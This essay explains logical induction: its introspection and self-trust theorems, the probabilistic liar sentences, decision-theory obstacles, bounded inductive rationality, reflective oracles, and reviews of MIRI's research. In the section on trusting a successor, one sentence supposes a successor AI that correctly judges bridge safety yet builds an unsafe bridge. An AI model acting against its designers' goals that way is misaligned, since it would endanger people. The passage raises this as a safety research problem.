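The sentence χₙ is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 0.8. If its price that day were 0.7, it would be true, and a share bought for 70 cents would pay $1. If its price were 0.9, it would be false, and anyone who sold a share would keep 90 cents. Efficient traders would exploit either mistake if it kept happening, so the price on day n tends to 0.8 as n grows.

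The price ends up so close to 0.8 that traders can't tell which side it will fall on. It also has to look about 80% likely to land just below 0.8. If that looked more likely, traders could profit on average by buying, and if it looked less likely, by selling. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to being asked by a friend with a precise brain scanner how likely you think it is that, at 10 a.m. tomorrow, you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. The claim becomes false if your probability for it reaches 80%, so it gets pushed towards 80%.

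An inductor's prices for most claims about its own prices are accurate. The introspection theorem covers any efficiently computable sequence of sentences φₙ, with lower and upper bounds aₙ and bₙ that may depend continuously on the prices. For any efficiently computable margins δₙ > 0 that shrink to 0, there are errors εₙ > 0, also shrinking to 0, such that on every day n:

- if aₙ + δₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ − δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") > 1 − εₙ;
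- if Pₙ(φₙ) is below aₙ − δₙ or above bₙ + δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") < εₙ.

With bounds of 0.7 and 0.9 and a margin of 0.01, if the price of φₙ is 0.75, the inductor assigns a probability near 1 to the statement that this price lies between the bounds. If the price is 0.65, it assigns that statement a probability near 0. At 0.705, which is within the margin of the lower bound, there is no guarantee either way. The prices of the liar sentences fall in this kind of gap. The 2013 proposal for self-describing probabilities left a similar gap, but a program can compute the inductor's prices, unlike the probabilities in that proposal.

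The sceptic's best reply is that the definition leaves out discontinuous traders. A trader that buys χₙ at any price below 0.8 and sells at any other price wins at least 20 cents a share every day. The inductor's price for χₙ is therefore always wrong by at least 0.2. Garrabrant and colleagues accept this error, and argue that a market needs something like continuity to price claims about itself accurately. Gödel's own sentence is different because it concerns proof in PA, and it remains independent of PA whatever the market does.

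### Trust in later beliefs

Löb's theorem blocks the reflection principle, □φ → φ, for every φ that PA doesn't prove. The inductor has a weaker kind of self-trust.

A logical inductor's price for φₙ today is about equal to the price it expects to give later. Suppose φ costs 50 cents today, while a contract that pays whatever φ costs on a later day sells for 60 cents. A trader can sell the contract, buy φ and keep 10 cents. On the later day, it sells φ for exactly what it owes on the contract. If gaps like this kept appearing, the trader would exploit the market, so an inductor can't keep pricing sentences low while expecting to price them high later.

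The self-trust theorem goes further, and its exact statement needs some notation. Let f(n) be a day later than n that a program can compute in time polynomial in f(n). Write qₙ for the price of φₙ on day f(n), and pₙ for a threshold, which may depend continuously on the prices up to day n. For a width δₙ > 0, define the weight

wₙ = 0 if qₙ ≤ pₙ; (qₙ − pₙ)/δₙ if pₙ < qₙ ≤ pₙ + δₙ; and 1 if qₙ > pₙ + δₙ.

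Let 1(φₙ) be 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. For a quantity X between 0 and 1, let Eₙ[X] be its expected value on day n, which is the average of the day-n prices of "X > 0", "X > 1/n", and so on up to "X > (n−1)/n". Then for all efficiently computable sequences of sentences φₙ and widths δₙ, there are errors εₙ that shrink to 0 such that

Eₙ[1(φₙ) × wₙ] ≥ pₙ × Eₙ[wₙ] − εₙ.

Roughly, if the inductor conditions today on later assigning φₙ a probability above pₙ, it assigns φₙ a probability of at least about pₙ. This holds even if its unconditional probability for φₙ is low today.

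With a threshold of 0.95 and a width of 0.01, the weight is 0 for later prices up to 0.95, one half at 0.955, and 1 from 0.96 upwards. Suppose the inductor today gives probability 0.4 to a later price above 0.96 and 0.6 to one below 0.95. The expected weight is then 0.4, so the inductor must give a probability of at least about 0.38 to φₙ being true and its later price being high. Dividing by 0.4 shows that the probability of φₙ, given a high later price, must be at least about 0.95. If the expected weight were only 0.001, an error of 0.001 would make the inequality trivial, so the theorem guarantees little about later beliefs that the inductor considers very improbable.

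The threshold must be gradual. Let φₙ be the sentence "this sentence's price on day f(n) is below 0.5", and replace the weight with a sharp one that is 1 when the later price is 0.5 or more and 0 otherwise. PA proves that φₙ is false if its later price is 0.5 or more, so the left side tends to 0. The later price will be extremely close to 0.5, and today the inductor gives about even odds on which side of 0.5 it will fall. The right side is therefore about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the inequality fails. With a gradual weight, a later price just above 0.5 gets a weight near 0, so both sides are near 0 and the inequality holds. It also holds if the threshold is 0.49 and the width 0.005, because the weight is then about 1, which makes the left side about 0.5 and the right side about 0.49.

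The liar sentences also show where Löb's argument fails. Step 3 of the proof uses the fact that □A implies □□A, because if PA proves something, it also proves that it proves it. This implication can fail when □A instead means "the price of A is at least 0.999". Suppose A is the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 0.999". Its price tends to 0.999, and on infinitely many days it is at or slightly above that figure. On those days □A is true, but □A is the negation of A, so its price is near 0.001 and □□A is false by a wide margin. Without the implication, the proof can't move from □ψ to □φ, which the remaining steps need. Step 3 also chains conclusions together, which weakens probabilities. If A and "A implies B" each have probability 0.8, B may have a probability of only 0.6.

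Defenders are right that Löb's theorem doesn't forbid a reasoner from having this sort of confidence in itself, which was not obvious in 2013. But the theorem still limits what the inductor can become certain of. If PA can't prove φ, it can't prove □φ → φ either, so non-dogmatism keeps the limiting probability of □φ → φ below 1. The inductor therefore becomes certain of an instance of the reflection principle only if it also becomes certain of φ.

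A logical inductor's trust in its later prices is approximate and holds in the limit along a sequence of sentences, so it guarantees nothing about a single sentence on a single day. This self-trust also differs from reflection, which concerns whether PA's theorems are true. It applies to the same inductor running the same algorithm on the same deductive process, and doesn't extend to a successor with a different design.

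## Whether the result bears on AI systems that reason about themselves

Garrabrant and colleagues offer the logical induction algorithm as an ideal to compare practical systems with, and nobody proposes running it inside an AI system. Solomonoff's predictor is a similar ideal for forecasting observations. No computer can run that predictor, but its basic method of consulting many experts, rewarding the accurate ones and penalising complexity is now common in statistics and machine learning. Garrabrant and colleagues hope that logical induction will supply a similar method for reasoning about mathematics and programs.

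An AI system that rewrites its own code, or predicts what it will conclude tomorrow, is uncertain about computations it has not finished. A logical inductor is a program that forms accurate beliefs about its own probabilities and comes to trust its later ones, so the paradoxes of self-reference don't rule such programs out. Garrabrant and colleagues expect practical systems to be easier to make reliable if designers can relate the systems' shortcuts to an algorithm that provably behaves well.

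Part of the comparison with Solomonoff is a theorem. Suppose we add an endless list of new symbols b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on to the language of PA, none of which PA's axioms mention. Each might stand for one bit of a webcam feed. Then, for some constant C > 0, the inductor's limiting probability for any finite string of bits is at least C times the probability that Solomonoff's predictor gives it. The inductor also does better on arithmetic, because it gives a positive probability to all of PA's infinitely many axioms being true together, while Solomonoff's predictor gives this probability zero.

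### Predicting another program

A program that uses Löb's theorem to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma either has found a proof that the other program will cooperate or has not, with no degrees of confidence in between. Levine points out that an agent facing an unfamiliar program may need graded confidence about it before any proof is available, and suggests logical induction as one way to provide this. If φ is the sentence "the other program cooperates", the agent can act on the price of φ while it keeps searching for a proof.

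The value of this depends on how many games the agent plays. Suppose it meets a long series of opponents from a family of programs that it can list efficiently, each of which provably cooperates. By provability induction, the probability it assigns on day n to "the nth opponent cooperates" tends to 1, even if the proofs are too long to find in time. In a single game, the agent must assign a probability to one sentence by one deadline, and no theorem determines what that probability will be.

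The opponents may also be able to read the agent's prices. Suppose each opponent cooperates exactly when the agent's price for the sentence "this opponent cooperates" is below 0.8. These are the probabilistic liar sentences again, so the price tends to 0.8 and the agent can't tell what its opponent will do.

### From beliefs to choices

An inductor assigns probabilities but doesn't act on them. The obvious way to turn it into an agent is to have it choose the action with the highest expected payoff according to those probabilities. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, showed that this can fail even when the choice is between $5 and $10.

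To evaluate taking the $10, the agent divides the price of "I take the $10 and receive $10" by the price of "I take the $10". Suppose these prices are 0.00001 and 0.0001. PA proves the two sentences equivalent, and their prices are almost equal, but the ratio is only 10%. If the agent thinks it would otherwise receive nothing, it expects just $1 from taking the $10, so it takes the $5. Both sentences are then false, so their low prices look correct. The gap between the prices can shrink so quickly from day to day that no efficient trader exploits it, and the agent may go on taking $5 forever. Garrabrant attributes the problem to an agent's inability to observe the results of actions it doesn't take.

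The other obstacle in the title concerns plans made under logical uncertainty. An agent might agree to pay $1 if some far-off digit of pi is odd, in return for $10 if it is even. Once it has calculated that the digit is odd, paying looks like a loss. To keep to such plans, an agent must go on calculating while still judging the plan by what it believed beforehand, and Garrabrant found no way to do this with a logical inductor.

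One way to fix the $5 and $10 problem is to make the agent occasionally act at random, so that it tries every action. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) agree that randomising can help but think that a theory of rationality shouldn't require it. They instead apply the betting idea directly to choices.

Their agent faces an endless series of decisions, each with a finite list of options and a reward between 0 and 1. It consults a collection of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent holds an auction in every round:

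1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, but no more than its current wealth.
2. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward.
4. Every hypothesis receives a small allowance.

A hypothesis that promises 0.9 but delivers 0.5 on average loses 0.4 each time it wins, so it soon runs out of wealth. The allowances let it compete again later, because each hypothesis receives an unlimited amount over time. But the total the agent hands out per round shrinks towards 0 on average, so the agent can't keep overvaluing its choices.

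Oesterheld and colleagues call an agent boundedly rational if it meets two conditions. In the limit, the rewards it estimates must not exceed the rewards it receives, on average. If a hypothesis infinitely often predicts a higher reward than the agent does, the agent must also have tested that hypothesis often enough for the total shortfall of rewards against its predictions to grow without bound.

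Such an agent learns to take the $10, because when a hypothesis recommends the $10 and predicts the correct reward, the reward never falls short of the prediction. The agent can also handle a choice that leads a logically omniscient agent into contradiction. Option A pays 0.5, and option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A and 0 if it chooses B. An omniscient agent that knew it would choose A would see that B was worth 1 and switch, contradicting what it knew. The bounded agent learns to take the 0.5 almost every time.

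These results still concern averages over unlimited time, and the agent considers only the reward in the current round. The theorem shows that two such agents can learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it does not imply that they will, because they could also settle close to any other outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee alone. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether their theory can help build better real-world systems.

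### Guarantees without a deadline

A practical system has to decide by some date, so it matters when an inductor's guarantees take effect. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can determine this in general. Suppose that a program could compute, for every sentence φ and margin ε > 0, a day f(φ, ε) such that

if PA ⊢ φ, then Pₙ(φ) > 1 − ε for all n > f(φ, ε).

We could then find out whether PA proves any given sentence φ:

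1. Search for a proof of φ.
2. At the same time, search for a whole number b and a day n > f(φ, 1/b) on which the price of φ is at most 1 − 1/b.
3. If φ is a theorem, the search for a proof succeeds and the search through the prices never does.
4. If φ is not a theorem, non-dogmatism keeps its limiting price below 1, so the search through the prices succeeds.

No program can determine for every sentence whether PA proves it, so no program can compute f.

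This objection is weaker than it seems, because the argument applies to any computable method that becomes certain of all theorems and of nothing else. Ordinary proof search has the same problem, since no computable function of a theorem's length bounds the length of its shortest proof. Useful bounds might still exist for particular families of sentences. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) identifies the lack of known bounds as a gap, because the theory doesn't estimate how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task. The theory also puts no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do, and that limit might matter even more to someone overseeing an AI system.

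More damagingly, the criterion doesn't constrain any finite stretch of time. If we replaced a logical inductor's first million days of prices with arbitrary numbers, it would still be a logical inductor. Suppose that a trader exploited the altered market. We could build the altered prices into its program, so that it made the same later trades in the original market. Its gains would differ by only a finite amount, so it would exploit the original market too, which is impossible. Every real system runs for a finite time, so no record of its behaviour could show whether it meets the criterion.

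The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues constructed behaves better than the criterion requires. MarketMaker keeps the trading firm's total gain below $1, and the firm's traders can lose at most $2 between them. So if trader k's losses stay within a budget of b dollars, it can never gain more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars from the day it joins. For trader 3 with a budget of $5, the limit is $768. If that trader gains 10 cents whenever the market makes a certain mistake, the market can make the mistake at most 7,680 times. This is a guarantee about finite time, but it weakens very quickly for traders later in the list. For trader 100 with the same budget, the limit is about 10³² dollars.

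There is also disagreement about whether the criterion picks out the right reasoners. It seems too narrow because it excludes a market that publishes the limiting prices P∞ on the first day and never changes them. An efficient trader could exploit those prices even though they are coherent. The criterion also seems too broad because it refers to a single deductive process, so a market could meet it by having foreknowledge of that process built in instead of by learning.

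One answer is to require a method to work for every deductive process. An unpublished result, mostly Sam Eisenstat's work, reportedly shows that under this requirement, any method that meets a looser criterion allowing unchanging prices also meets the original criterion. If so, the original criterion's narrowness matters little for general-purpose methods.

### The cost of running it

Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm's running time "abysmal". For every list of prices it tries, the algorithm considers each way of labelling the traded sentences true or false. For 100 sentences, there are about 10³⁰ ways.

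A user also can't make the algorithm concentrate on sentences related to a particular question, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that a separate program could decide what to work on and consult a partly trained inductor about which facts are likely to be related. They describe this idea as purely speculative.

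They also sketch a more practical version of the method. It would cover a narrow subject, use only very fast traders, and find approximately stable prices by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains neural networks. In 2016 they had not tested whether it would learn logical patterns well. Searches of the arXiv preprint server for papers since mid-2024 found no experiment that tests or applies logical induction in a trained model. Researchers do measure whether language models' stated confidence matches their accuracy, but this doesn't test these theorems, which concern endless sequences of prices that no efficient trader can exploit.

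### Trust in a successor

The argument for self-trust relies on traders who buy a share today and sell it later in the same market, so it doesn't cover a successor that uses a different algorithm and sets its own prices.

An inductor can still learn about a successor as it learns about any other program. If the successor's forecasts keep turning out to be correct, and the deductive process confirms this soon enough, traders who follow the forecasts will make money and move prices towards the forecasts. But this trust depends on a track record, which an agent doesn't have when deciding whether to switch on a new successor.

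Whether an agent can trust its successor's goals is a separate problem, because an inductor's prices represent only beliefs. An agent might correctly expect its successor to judge which bridge designs are safe, but the successor could use that knowledge to build an unsafe one. A self-improving agent therefore needs more than a way around Löb's obstacle.

### Reflective oracles and heuristic arguments

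Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano took another approach to self-reference in 2015 with the reflective oracle. This is an imaginary device that answers whether a program's probability of outputting 1 is above a given threshold, even if the program consults the oracle. When the probability is exactly at the threshold, the oracle may answer at random. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle returns yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, which puts its probability exactly at the threshold, where random answers are allowed.

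*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to extend AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent that plans with Solomonoff's predictor. The extended agents predict their own actions as well as their observations. The oracle lets each agent consider hypotheses about worlds that contain agents like itself, so the agents can predict one another without an endless regress of "I predict that you predict". An agent playing the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy can reason that the copy will make the same choice, and so cooperate.

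A reflective oracle makes these predictions consistent from the start, but no ordinary computer can provide one. A logical inductor can run on an ordinary computer, but its beliefs become consistent only over time. Both approaches have trouble with untried actions. Meulemans and colleagues note that an agent convinced that any change in its behaviour would be disastrous never finds out that it is wrong, much like the agent that keeps taking $5. They regard neural networks trained on data from interacting agents as a practical counterpart to their predictor, but consider it an open problem to train such networks to approximate ideal Bayesian prediction reliably.

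The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano founded, studies heuristic arguments, which estimate mathematical quantities without proving them. The approach, which Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu set out in 2022, treats quantities as independent until someone points out a connection. If A is true for half of a circuit's inputs and B for a third, the first estimate is that both are true for one sixth. An argument that A and B depend on the same wire would then change that estimate. The arguments behind each estimate are explicit, whereas a logical inductor's price reflects the past success of many traders and is hard to explain. Heuristic arguments are therefore better suited to examining a particular neural network, though the three researchers left open how to build a general algorithm that weighs them.

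### How reviewers judged the work

The grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations about its research, and the following year recommended a further $3.75 million over three years. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) attributes the increase largely to a "very positive review" of logical induction by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of the value of MIRI's research overall, but thought there was now a much stronger case that it might prove extremely valuable. One anonymous review is some evidence that the work is good, but weak evidence that it will help anyone build AI systems.

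Open Philanthropy had also commissioned reviews of three earlier MIRI papers, and some of the criticisms apply to logical induction. One reviewer doubted that behaviour over unlimited time was the right thing to study, and wanted to know whether a fixed system behaves reasonably. The reviewer preferred work such as double Q-learning, which corrects a common learning algorithm's tendency to overestimate future rewards. Another reviewer expected AI systems to reason by rules of thumb and therefore never encounter the logical obstacles that concerned MIRI.

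Soares (2016), a co-author of the logical induction paper, replied on the institute's behalf in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*. He agreed that work on fixed systems was worthwhile but thought that machine learning researchers were already well placed to do it. He replied that rules of thumb probably won't work well if they approximate a method that wouldn't work. He also agreed that advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic, and that probabilistic reasoners would probably avoid the problems that Löb's theorem creates for proof.

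Soares thought the main disagreement was about two other claims, both of which he accepted. The first was that AI smarter than humans would be very hard to make safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and the second was that basic research could influence which kind of AI arrived first. Ten years later, Levine reports that even the engineers who design AI systems often can't understand how the systems reason except by reading the text they produce as they work. Basic research has evidently not yet led to systems whose reasoning people understand in a principled way. That counts against Soares's hope of influencing which AI came first, but it doesn't settle whether safety requires such an understanding.
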